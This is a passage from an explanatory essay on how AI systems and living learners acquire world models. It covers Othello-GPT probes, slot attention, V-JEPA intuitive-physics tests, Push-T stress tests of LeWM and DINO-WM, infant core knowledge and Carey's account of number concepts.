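Many agents learn only one task and need to know much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an investigator who initially regards every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is best for one particular reward. In an environment with S states and A actions, learning that policy provides exactly S × log₂ A bits of information about the transition probabilities, for any reward that differs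 between at least two states.

For an environment the size of the desk, that is 50 × log₂ 3, or about 79 bits. The full transition table has 7,350 independent probabilities. The proof uses a symmetry. If two actions in a state swap effects, the best choice changes to match, so each of the 3⁵⁰ possible policies is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning the best action in one state rules out two-thirds of the possibilities, but it doesn't reveal how often a drag works.

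An explicit model trained for one reward can leave out just as much. Two models are *value equivalent* for a task if they assign the same values to the courses of action that matter for it, even if they disagree about everything else. If the goal is to get the clip into cell five, the desk planner's model could predict that leftward drags always fail, and the planner would still choose the right actions and forecast the right number of them. But its plans for cell one would be useless. The model in MuZero (2020), DeepMind's game-playing agent, learned to predict rewards, future returns and the agent's own choice of moves, but didn't have to reproduce the board or the screen.

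Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, showed that a predictive model can arise without a prediction loss. Their agent had to swing up and balance a pole hanging from a simulated cart. It saw the real state only some of the time, at random. At other steps, an internal network supplied a substitute based on the previous observation and action. The researchers trained the network and the policy together on the task's reward alone, and never compared the substitutes with the real states. The agent solved the task when it saw only 10% of the real states, and about half the time when it saw 5%.

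Freeman and colleagues tested whether the network had become a usable model by training new policies entirely inside it and then running them on the real task. Some of these policies could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. Such networks produced better policies than a network of the same size trained to predict the next observation, but not better than a predictor ten times wider. A small network may therefore benefit from modeling mainly what the task needs.

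The network learned only a partial model, however. In one learned model, the pole balanced at a tilt. Freeman and colleagues explain that an agent can keep an upright pole balanced with only an occasional look at the real state, so the network mainly had to learn the harder swing-up. Agents that saw the real state more often could solve the task without predictions, and their networks never became useful models. Brooks was right in this case, since an agent that can look often enough has little need for a model.

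### Do goals decide what an agent notices?

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that an agent's description of the world and its preferences develop together from its goals, rather than the description coming first. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to know which cars are taxis and whether they are free. According to the paper, there is typically no single correct set of states for a living creature to discover.

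Amir and colleagues draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of around the seventh century, who held that people group things by the purposes they serve. Different objects count as cups for a thirsty person because they can all hold a drink. Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. A *telic state* is a group of distributions that rank equally under the goal. If a person only wants to reach the park, all routes that get there belong to the same group. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form a separate group.

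This is a plausible account of how an agent with limited attention simplifies a decision. It also fits Nayebi's result that tasks determine which distinctions an agent must make. It helps explain why an image predictor can omit a small paperclip, since the predictor has no goal that makes the clip worth keeping.

But the theory doesn't show that a world model has to start from a goal. To keep the problem simple, Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, and they set aside how it acquires one. In their example, the walker who decides to get coffee must already know which routes pass the café in order to regroup them. A walker who remembered only that every route leads to the park would have to explore them again.

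## Must objects such as paperclips be built in beforehand?

Amir and colleagues' walker starts with a model that already contains a park and several cafés. Dmytry expected programmers to encode such objects in a machine's model by hand. Programmers could write a list of concepts that includes paperclips, or build a network that divides every scene into objects without specifying which objects exist. They could also do neither and train a general network to predict its data.

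### Writing the concepts down

In 1984, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, the best-known attempt at a full list. People wrote down everyday knowledge as statements in formal logic. Given the statements that paperclips are usually made of steel and that magnets attract steel, a reasoning program can conclude that a magnet will usually attract a paperclip.

A concept built in by hand has a name, so a goal can refer to it immediately, and a person can read the entry and correct it. But building concepts in this way takes a lot of labour. Lenat's team wrote millions of statements over several decades, and people still had to add whatever was missing. A statement about steel also doesn't help a robot find the clip in a camera image or predict when the clip will slip off the magnet.

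A programmer can instead write part of the model and let the machine learn the rest. Koen Holtman, a systems researcher, defended this approach in an online exchange with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes expects advanced AI systems to learn their whole world model from scratch because he thinks the human brain does. In his view, the cortex holds the world model and starts with random connections or something equivalent.

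Holtman called learning everything from scratch a fashion in machine learning research, and said that engineers who build industrial robots and self-driving cars had never stopped hand-coding parts of their models. He also questioned the brain as an example of learning from scratch. Even if individual connections in the visual cortex start out random, evolution has fixed its broad wiring, which amounts to a hand-coded assumption.

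He prefers a graph in which each node stands for part of the world and arrows show what influences what. Either a programmer or a training process supplies each node's probabilities. For the desk, a programmer could write the 142 state-action pairs whose outcomes are certain and leave the machine to learn the eight drags. The machine would then need much less data, as long as the programmer got the 142 pairs right.

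Byrnes was concerned about things the programmer had left out, such as a piece of Styrofoam stuck to a robot's leg. The machine needs to add its own unlabelled nodes for these. It may also develop a richer concept of something the programmer has already labelled, and then stop using the labelled node. Byrnes was thinking mainly of a hand-coded model of people. A machine might apply it to teddy bears, or ignore it and model people from scratch as complicated machines. In either case, a goal attached to the hand-coded model would go wrong.

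Holtman replied that a single node in his graphs typically covers a huge part of the world's state, rather than one concept, and that the details are inside learned functions. Byrnes could not see how this solved his problem. Holtman agreed that his work was about a different problem, namely what changes a designer can make without decoding those functions.

Holtman's approach is practical, but it doesn't provide the encoded paperclip that Dmytry asked for. In a graph with such large nodes, the paperclip would be represented somewhere inside a learned function, without a label. A separate node for paperclips would provide the label but also introduce the risk that Byrnes describes.

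### A network that assumes there are objects

Slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds in the assumption that a scene consists of separate objects, but it doesn't specify what those objects are.

First, an encoder turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers. The network also has a fixed number of *slots*, which are lists of numbers that start out random. It calculates how well each patch matches each slot, then divides the patch among the slots in shares that add up to 1:

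share of slot k = exp(score of slot k) / Σ exp(score of each slot).

The slots therefore compete for each patch. Suppose the paperclip patch scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, while the magnet patch scores 0 with slot A and 1 with slot B. Slot A then gets 88% of the paperclip patch and 27% of the magnet patch, and slot B gets the rest of each.

Next, each slot takes an average of the patches, weighted by its shares. Slot A's average is 77% clip and 23% magnet, and slot B's is 14% clip and 86% magnet. A small network uses these averages to update the slots, and the process repeats, typically three times. Slot A now resembles the clip more closely, so it tends to get a larger share of the clip patch in the next round. Finally, a decoder rebuilds the image from the slots, and the reconstruction error trains the whole system.

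This gives a planner a separate list of numbers for each object, which it can follow over time. But the designer has to choose the number of slots, and some things, such as spilled water or a heap of sand, don't divide neatly into objects. A slot also may not match what a person would call an object.

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues tested whether clean slots help with planning. They used Push-T, a simulated task in which a small pusher moves a T-shaped block into position. They saved a slot encoder at different points in its training, then trained a world model on each saved version. Planning was more successful when the slots separated the objects more cleanly (a correlation of 0.96), but it levelled off once the separation was good. The encoder may have improved in other ways during training, so the correlation doesn't prove that separation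 caused all of the gain.

With good slots, the planner succeeded 84.7% of the time. With an older encoder, whose slots split objects up and mixed them with the background, it still succeeded 74.7% of the time. An earlier system had made up for these poor slots by adding readings of the pusher's position and training the network to predict hidden slots from visible ones. Together, these additions raised the older encoder's success rate to 85.3%, but neither was necessary with good slots.

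### Surprise at impossible events

A general network has no slots and no list of concepts. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a network still learns how objects behave. The paper uses V-JEPA, which, like its successor V-JEPA 2, learns by predicting the codes of hidden parts of a video.

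The test comes from research on infants. The network is given two videos that are almost identical, except that one shows something impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen is removed. At each moment, the network predicts the code of the next few frames. The researchers measured its surprise as the distance between the predicted code and the actual one, averaged over the video. The network passes if its surprise is greater for the impossible video, so guessing would pass 50% of the time.

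V-JEPA was right for 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, another simulated set that covers more physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which consists of real videos. Garrido and colleagues had not trained it on any of these tests. For each principle, they gave it the number of past frames that produced the best score, but using a fixed number made only a small difference.

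VideoMAEv2, a network that also fills in hidden parts of videos but predicts the pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA may have done better because it can leave out unpredictable detail, but the two networks also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting codes. Two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did about as badly as VideoMAEv2, but both date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

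The average for GRASP hides large differences between principles. The table shows results for a smaller version of V-JEPA, trained on tutorial videos.

| Principle in GRASP | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported objects fall off a platform | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Dropped objects fall | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects don't vanish | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | 65.0% | 55.0% |
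| Objects don't change course by themselves | 62.0% | 54.3% |

The untrained networks scored above 50% because some of the videos contain unintended clues. V-JEPA did not do significantly better than them on tests of whether objects keep their colour, pass through each other, or move when something hits them. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself to understand how they interact. A later opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), also argues that watching may not be enough.

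The content of the videos mattered more than their number. V-JEPA scored close to chance when trained only on short clips of hand movements and similar motions, but above 70% on every principle in IntPhys after repeated training on just 128 hours of tutorials.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can learn these principles without built-in knowledge of objects. The IntPhys result is good evidence for this, but it shows only that the network's predictions depend on objects continuing to exist. Unlike a slot model, the network may not have a separate representation for each object.

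### A board inside a list of moves

Researchers have looked inside a network more directly using Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in written game records. Its training data contained only sequences of moves such as "D3, C5", without the rules or a picture of the board.

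To find out whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board, researchers trained a small second network, called a *probe*, to read from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe read the board accurately in games it had not seen. A probe trained to read an untrained network did much worse, so most of the knowledge was in Othello-GPT, not the probe.

But a network can contain information that it doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They stopped Othello-GPT in the middle of a game, adjusted its internal activity until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour, and let the network continue. Its predictions changed to match the legal moves on the altered board. This worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game, which the network could not have memorised. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT works out its predictions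 from an internal board that nobody built in.

The researchers had looked for a board of black and white discs inside the network, but the simplest kind of probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activity, did poorly at telling black from white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that this probe works well if the labels are "mine" and "my opponent's", from the point of view of the player about to move. The network had learned to represent the discs, but by owner rather than by color.

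### Routes without a map

Othello-GPT also provides some of the evidence against. Li and colleagues had trained one version on artificial games of random legal moves and another on championship games. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues tested both by replacing some of the network's moves with other legal moves and letting it continue. The version trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly legal games, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

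Random games include positions that good players avoid, so training on them does more to make a network learn the rules. Klindt and colleagues found the same pattern with the robot arm, where data from a trained policy produced a worse code. The championship collection was also much smaller, which probably explains part of the difference.

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used taxi routes in New York. The networks learned to predict the next turn in a list of directions, and the turns they predicted were almost always legal. To test whether a network had learned a map, the researchers used pairs of routes that lead to the same junction, on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are possible from that junction whichever route the taxi took, so a network that has learned the map should treat the two routes alike.

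One network trained on random routes treated both routes in a pair alike 100% of the time when the researchers checked only the next turn. The figure fell to 50% when they checked longer continuations. In the other half of the pairs, the network accepted some series of turns after one route but rejected it after the other, even though both routes had brought the taxi to the same place.

The second study by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), tested whether a network that predicts the orbits of planets has learned Newton's law of gravity. The law gives the force between two bodies as G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After the network had learned to predict orbits accurately, the researchers trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. If its knowledge were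 organised around Newton's law, it should generalise from these examples to the correct forces. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predicted forces, and the formula it found made no physical sense.

A network can predict an orbit without any notion of force. Suppose a planet moves in a circle around its star, and a telescope records its position at regular intervals. If the planet moves through an angle θ each time, each of its coordinates, measured from the star, follows the rule

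next = 2 cos θ × present − previous.

For an angle of 10 degrees, the multiplier is 1.97. A network can work out the multiplier from earlier positions and then predict the circle forever. The rule contains no masses or distances, so it is useless for predicting what happens when a second planet passes close by. (Real orbits are ellipses and need a more complicated rule, but the same applies.)

This is weaker evidence than an intervention such as the one on Othello-GPT, because a network could contain something equivalent to the force in a form that a little extra training doesn't bring out. But the study does show that accurate orbits are poor evidence that a network has learned the law behind them.

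### Why accurate prediction can hide a wrong model

Training reduces errors only on situations in the data, so two models can make identical predictions there and completely different ones elsewhere.

Suppose all the recordings of the desk show a skilled operator moving the magnet over the clip with the magnet off, then switching it on and dragging the clip to cell five. In these recordings, the magnet is always on when it leaves the clip's cell. A model could therefore learn that the clip follows the magnet nine times in ten, whether the magnet is on or off, and its prediction loss would be as low as the correct model's.

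Now the magnet is in cell one, switched off, and the clip is in cell three. The correct plan takes about 5.4 actions. The faulty model predicts that the planner can skip the switch and finish in 4.4, so the planner skips it and the clip doesn't move. In the model, this counts as the one-in-ten failure, so the planner tries again, and it will keep trying indefinitely unless the model learns from its mistakes.

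More recordings of the same operator wouldn't help, and a preference for simple explanations could make things worse, because the faulty rule is shorter than the correct one. But a few random actions would solve the problem. If the switched-off magnet leaves the clip behind three times in a row, the correct model assigns this a probability of 1 and the faulty model assigns it 0.001.

### A stress test of current world models

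*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a set of tests that change a simulated world after a model has been trained on it. LeCun, one of the researchers, also helped develop the three world models in the table below. LeWM and PLDM train their own encoders on recordings of the task, while DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder already trained on a large collection of images.

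The models learned Push-T from recordings of an expert. In each test, the planner received a picture of the goal, taken from 25 steps later in a recording, and had 50 steps to reach it. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Source of start and goal | Change to the scene | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings | None | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Random actions | None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
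| Random actions | Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Random actions | Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Random actions | Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Random actions | Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Random actions | Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Much of the damage happens before the scene changes at all. When the starting positions and goals come from random actions instead of an expert's, DINO-WM's success rate falls from 92% to 20%. The effect of a new colour should therefore be measured against the second row. By that measure, a different background is disastrous for LeWM and PLDM, while a new block colour makes almost no difference to DINO-WM. (If the lower rows rest on 50 trials each, as the first row does, differences of a few points mean little.)

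The failures with colour are the most revealing, because the background's colour doesn't affect how the block moves. LeWM still worked on near-white backgrounds and on green ones, which match the target marker in the original scene, but it mostly failed on strong red, blue or purple ones. Maes and colleagues suggest that it had learned particular colour contrasts instead of the layout of the task. Changing the block's shape is a harder test, because it changes what happens when the pusher touches the block.

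Maes and colleagues also found that, within each test condition, LeWM's prediction errors were much the same for plans that worked and plans that failed. The same was true of PLDM. Zholus and colleagues had found that RoboJEPA models with lower prediction error planned better. The two findings are compatible because Zholus and colleagues compared different models, while Maes and colleagues compared individual attempts by the same model. A later paper, *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), divides the possible causes of planning failure despite low prediction error into failures of representation, dynamics and decision. The problem with the painted background looks like a failure of representation, and the ignored switch on the desk is a failure of dynamics.

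Nazirjonov and colleagues made similar changes to Push-T in August 2026 and obtained similar results, although they did not set out to repeat the stress test. When they changed the appearance of objects, LeWM's performance collapsed and DINO-WM's fell moderately. Their slot model did best. Every model failed when an object's shape changed.

Their comparison also helps to separate the effects of pretraining and object structure on robustness. The slot model and DINO-WM both use frozen encoders extensively pretrained on images, but only the slot model divides the scene into objects. Since both were far more robust than LeWM to changes in appearance, the researchers think pretraining was the main reason. Object structure seems to have added a smaller benefit.

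### When a learner will form the concept of a paperclip

Othello-GPT learned about discs because it could not predict legal moves well without them. If paperclips affect what a learner has to predict, it has the same reason to form a concept of them, and nobody would have to encode it. On the desk they affect its predictions a lot, because the clip and the magnet are the only things that move.

In ordinary video, learning to represent a paperclip may barely improve a network's predictions. If a paperclip covers four pixels of a 64-by-64 image and appears in one image out of a thousand, it accounts for about one millionth of the pixels the network has to predict. V-JEPA's poor results on collisions suggest that even common physical principles can be hard to learn when the relevant events are rare. Even a model with slots may put a small paperclip in the same slot as the desk. Nazirjonov and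 colleagues warn that the usual measures of slot quality are less informative when the objects that matter are small.

Text provides a much stronger incentive to learn about paperclips. A language model that gave the word "paperclip" a probability of one in a million would incur a loss of about 20 bits each time the word appeared. It can reduce this loss by learning where paperclips are found and what people do with them.

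A designer who knows that paperclips will matter can add videos of them to the training data, or let the learner play with a magnet and a box of office supplies. This takes much less work than writing out everyday knowledge by hand, as the Cyc project did.

The learner may also draw the boundaries of the concept differently from a person. If the paperclips and staples in its data look similar on camera and stick to the magnet equally well, a single concept for small steel things will predict almost as well as two concepts. A machine that used this single concept to pursue the goal of having more paperclips would count staples too.

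## Must the model come from an earlier capable learner?

Cousin_it's second machine gets its design from the first, but not every world model can come from something that already understood the world. Each supplier would need an earlier one, and the chain can't go back forever. The first cells on Earth had no model of their surroundings, but humans, who descend from them, do. Somewhere in between, a process without a world model produced a creature that had one.

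The strict claim is therefore false. A weaker claim could still be true, that a learner without an earlier one to draw on would need far more experience than anyone could practically collect. That depends on what the learner inherits. It could inherit a finished model, such as the desk's transition table with all 150 pairs filled in; useful data, such as recordings of someone who is good with the magnet; or a learning procedure, such as the rule for counting outcomes. Someone can write the counting rule without knowing how often a drag works, which they would need to know to fill in the table. A skilled operator can produce good recordings without being able to explain the skill.

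### What infants begin with

Evolution did not need an earlier capable learner to produce brains that can predict. Animals that left more offspring passed on more of their genes, and over hundreds of millions of years this process produced such brains. Researchers disagree about how much of a human's world model is present at birth.

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, argues that infants start with part of one. In *What Babies Know* (2022), she describes several systems of "core knowledge", which cover objects, places, number and other people, among other things. The object system represents an object as a connected body that moves as a whole, follows a continuous path and affects other objects only by touching them. (A magnet that drags a clip without touching it breaks the last rule.)

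Much of the evidence comes from looking times. Infants look less at a display as they get used to it, and longer when something seems new. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983), Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod sliding back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Both were consistent with what the infants had seen, but the infants looked longer at the two pieces, apparently because they had taken the rod for a single object. Infants who had seen a stationary rod behind the block showed no such preference.

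But four-month-olds have already had a lot of visual experience. When Slater and colleagues ran a similar test on newborns in 1990, the newborns instead looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces before. *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants* (Valenza et al., 2006) found that newborns did seem to see one object if the rod jumped between positions instead of sliding. Infants may be born with the expectation but see smooth motion too poorly to use it, or they may learn much of it within weeks. Researchers can't control everything a human baby sees to find out which is true.

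### One object for a newborn chick

Justin Wood controlled what chicks saw by hatching them in darkness and raising each one alone for a week in a chamber where the only object was shown on a screen, turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object from a new angle and another showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object across all 11 new ranges of view. They could not have recognized it just by comparing raw images, because a new angle could change the image more than a different object did.

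Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave neural networks the same views. They rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera through it and collected 80,000 small images for each of four rearing conditions, or about two and a quarter hours of looking at ten images a second. The networks had no built-in knowledge of objects or space. They were trained mainly to give similar codes to views less than a third of a second apart and different codes to other views. This objective resembles the preference for slow codes in Klindt and colleagues' theorem.

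The researchers then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its codes to tell the two objects apart. All the networks recognised the objects from new angles at least as well as the chicks did. Untrained networks did worst, and recognition improved with more training images.

Unlike the chicks, the classifier had the help of labelled images of both objects. In the main test, these covered 11 of the 12 ranges of view, but the classifier still matched the chicks when its labels covered only one. The comparison of data is also rough, because the networks went through their images 100 times. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn's visual system has about 430,000 opportunities to learn in its first day, at ten per second for twelve waking hours.

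This is good evidence that a general learning procedure can produce one ability that might otherwise have looked innate, but it doesn't show that chicks acquire the ability in the same way. Recognising an object is also a small part of a world model. Lee, Pak and Wood (2021), in *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, note that chicks raised with a single object also remember it when it is out of sight, but Pandey and colleagues did not test their networks for this kind of memory.

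The chicks also inherited a tendency to stay near the first object they saw, which gave them many views of it. Human babies look at faces long before they have much use for a model of other people. Inherited habits of attention can improve a learner's data even if they contain no facts about objects or people.

### How much fits in a genome

In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares how much information the human genome can hold with how much is needed to specify the brain's wiring. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ in total. Specifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore take at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵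 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

The genome can therefore contain only compact rules for growing a brain, such as which types of neuron tend to connect, and not a complete list of connections. Zador still argues that most of what animals do comes from innate wiring, because many animals behave competently soon after birth, before they could have learned much. He thinks the need to compress the wiring into a genome favours simple circuits that work in many situations.

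The calculation allows for a small inherited model. LeWM, one of the world models in the earlier stress test, has 15 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they take up 480 million bits, or 8% of the genome's capacity. The genome has many other functions, and nobody knows how cells would build such a network from it. Still, Zador's numbers are compatible with Spelke's core knowledge, though they exclude an inherited, detailed model of the adult world.

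### Can a child build a concept it doesn't have?

Adults have concepts that go well beyond core knowledge, such as the number seven. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Susan Carey explains how children could build them. Infants can track about three individual objects and roughly compare larger quantities, but neither ability is enough to represent exactly seven.

Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" like a nursery rhyme, but if an experimenter asks for three toys, they may hand over a fistful. Over the next year or more, the child works out what "one" means, then "two", then "three". At some point the child notices that the next word in the list goes with one more object, and can then work out what the remaining words mean. In Carey's account, the list serves as a set of placeholders, since children know the order of the words before they know what the words mean.

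The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a basic concept in this way. He held that learning what a word means requires forming and testing a hypothesis. To test the hypothesis that "seven" applies to collections of seven things, a child must already be able to think about collections of seven things. The child therefore already has the concept and learns only its name. Carey's child seems to face the same difficulty, because noticing that each word means "one more" requires the idea of one more.

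Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) make a related objection in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap*. What a child knows about the first few number words fits both the ordinary numbers and a system that starts again at one after some large number. Something else must lead the child to prefer the ordinary numbers.

Fodor's argument would create a regress for world models if having a concept in advance meant having a model in advance. Solomonoff's predictor shows that the two are different. Its reference machine can run any program, so it can express every computable concept before it receives any data. But a description of the machine is short and contains nothing about magnets. Similarly, some setting of Othello-GPT's weights would represent the board, but the network didn't have that setting before training. A learner does need a way to express the right concept, but it can learn from data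 which concepts apply. Rips and colleagues are right, though, that the data alone won't always determine this.

The children in Carey's account also inherit the list of number words, which earlier people invented. Adults who speak Pirahã, an Amazonian language without such a list, have trouble matching larger quantities exactly. A few inherited words can apparently save a learner from making a difficult discovery alone.

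### Sixty-one hours from one child

In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues tested how much a network can learn from a child's own experience. They used 61 hours of video from a head camera that a child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video provided about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from adults speaking to the child. The researchers trained a network to give matching codes to frames and utterances that occurred together.

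In the test, the network received a word as text, such as "ball", and chose among four still images from the child's recordings. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet, scored 66.7% on the same test. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of frames and utterances before training, the score fell almost to chance. On pictures of isolated objects from outside the recordings, the network scored only about 35%.

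The recordings cover about 1% of the child's waking hours, so the child had far more to learn from than the network did. The network had the advantage of receiving written words, so it didn't have to find them in a stream of sound. It learned only which words go with which images, and nothing about the effects of actions. The result suggests that a network can begin to learn object words without built-in object concepts. But the adults knew what a ball was and tended to mention it when the child could see one, so the network benefited from their knowledge through the timing of what they said.

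### Text by people who had world models

A language model inherits much more of this kind of data. The sentence "magnets attract steel" sums up many observations that the model never has to make. The people who wrote its training text also divided the world into magnets, clips and desks, and mostly left out what nobody cares about. So however good or usable a language model's knowledge of physics is, it isn't an example of learning about the world without earlier learners.

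A network's reliance on human text is weaker evidence than it seems that a world model must come from an earlier capable learner. The network has to infer a model that would explain what people wrote, much as Othello-GPT inferred a board from lists of moves, because text does not contain a finished model to copy. Writers leave out what their readers already know, contradict one another and describe things that never happened. Much of their own knowledge came from other people, but if each piece of it is traced back far enough, somebody learned it by looking or trying.

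### Borrowed vision

With machines, researchers know exactly what each system inherited. DINO-WM and LeWM both plan towards the code of a goal image, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. The two differ mainly in where they get their encoders.

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a frozen copy of DINOv2, a network Meta had trained on unlabeled photographs. DINOv2 divides an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Zhou and colleagues trained only a predictor, with about 19 million parameters, to estimate the next image's patch numbers from those of recent images and the actions taken. They used random actions to collect 2,000 recordings of a ball in a maze and 1,000 of a robot arm moving a rope. For Push-T, the block-pushing task, they replayed expert recordings with various amounts of noise.

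The planner reached the goal in 98% of maze trials and 90% of Push-T trials. Success on Push-T fell to 44% when the planner used DINOv2's single summary code for the whole image instead of the patch codes, and to 42% with an encoder pretrained on videos of people handling objects. The maze was easy with any of these encoders. A borrowed encoder therefore helps with precise work only if its codes preserve the right details, in this case probably where things are.

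DINOv2 had learned nothing about the effects of pushing a block, so the predictor had to learn them from the recordings. DINO-WM succeeded in 8% of Push-T trials with 200 recordings, 48% with 1,000, and 92% with 18,500.

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM's encoder and predictor together from pixels. The loss is the squared error in predicting the next code, plus the Gaussian requirement from LeJEPA. Training takes a few hours on one graphics processor. LeWM describes an image with 192 numbers, compared with about 75,000 for DINO-WM, and plans up to 48 times faster. By their count, DINOv2 was trained on about 124 million images, roughly a hundred times as much data as LeWM.

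*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) lists success rates on four simulated tasks for both models and for PLDM, an older model that also learns its encoder from the recordings.

| Task | DINO-WM | LeWM | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room: go through a door to a target | 100% | 87% | 97% |
| Reacher: match a pose with a two-joint arm | 79% | 86% | 78% |
| Push-T: push a block into position | 74% | 96% | 78% |
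| Cube: move a cube with a robot arm | 86% | 74% | 65% |
| Average | 84.8% | 85.8% | 79.5% |

On average, the borrowed encoder gave no advantage, but the Push-T row exaggerates LeWM's lead. Maes and colleagues elsewhere give DINO-WM 92% on this task, and the table's lower figure may come from a version without direct readings of the pusher's position. Small differences between laboratories also mean little, because many write their own version of the same planning algorithm. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes and colleagues count at least five recent papers that did so.

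DINO-WM did better than LeWM on Cube, the most visually complex task. Its codes also held more information about some properties of the scene. For example, a linear formula could recover the rotation of the robot's hand fairly well from DINO-WM's codes (a correlation of 0.83) but poorly from LeWM's (0.12). Training on the photographs may have led DINOv2 to represent details that training on the Cube recordings did little to make LeWM represent. DINO-WM's codes are also about 400 times larger, so they can hold more of these details.

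*LeWAM* (2026) compares encoders within one system that combines a world model with a policy. An encoder trained with the rest of the system averaged 91.5% on four tasks with planning. A frozen DINOv2 averaged 82.7% with its summary code and 77.7% with the average of its patch codes. Neither DINOv2 version kept the grid of patches that had worked well for Zhou and colleagues, so the test probably understates what DINOv2 could contribute.

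A pretrained vision network may matter more when the task or the scene changes. Nazirjonov and colleagues thought pretraining was the main reason DINO-WM coped better than LeWM with new colours. How the earlier network learned also matters. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared several frozen video encoders by attaching the same kind of predictor to each and training it on opening a drawer and closing a door. On a task none of the predictors had trained on, the versions with V-JEPA encoders kept about nine-tenths of their success rate. The version with VideoMAEv2, which had learned by filling in missing pixels, never succeeded.

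### Recordings of competent behaviour

LeWM doesn't use a pretrained vision encoder, but it still depends on recordings of competent behaviour. Experts supplied its 20,000 Push-T recordings. Hand-written programs that could already reach the goal produced 10,000 recordings each for Two-Room and Cube, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning produced another 10,000 for Reacher. DINO-WM, by contrast, uses a pretrained vision encoder but learns from random actions on several tasks.

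*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how recordings of competent behaviour can mislead a model. In the Push-T data, a pusher that is far from the block almost always moves towards it, so a model can predict the next image well from the current one while ignoring the action. Similarly, in recordings from the desk, the magnet might always move right when the clip is to its right. A model could learn that the magnet moves right in this situation, and would still predict a move to the right when a planner evaluated a move to the left.

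To test for this, Nam and colleagues made eight new tasks from four familiar ones. In Avoid-T, for example, the pusher must stay away from the block. They checked that the positions and actions in the new tasks fell within the range of the training data, so that only the combinations were rare. Every type of model they tested, including LeWM and DINO-WM, had trouble with the new tasks. Predictors that received the exact positions of objects instead of images also got worse.

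This last result matters because perfect vision would not have solved the problem. A learner that starts from recordings of skilled behavior has the same gaps as the recordings, and has to try other actions itself to fill them.

### World models written as programs

A language model can also write a world model as a computer program. *WorldCoder* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that acts in a small world and records what happens. A language model then writes a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The agent tests this function on its recorded experience and sends any wrong predictions back to the language model, which revises the function. Once the function fits the recorded experience, a planner uses it to choose actions. The agent also favours functions that predict it can reach its goal, which leads it to try actions that might work.

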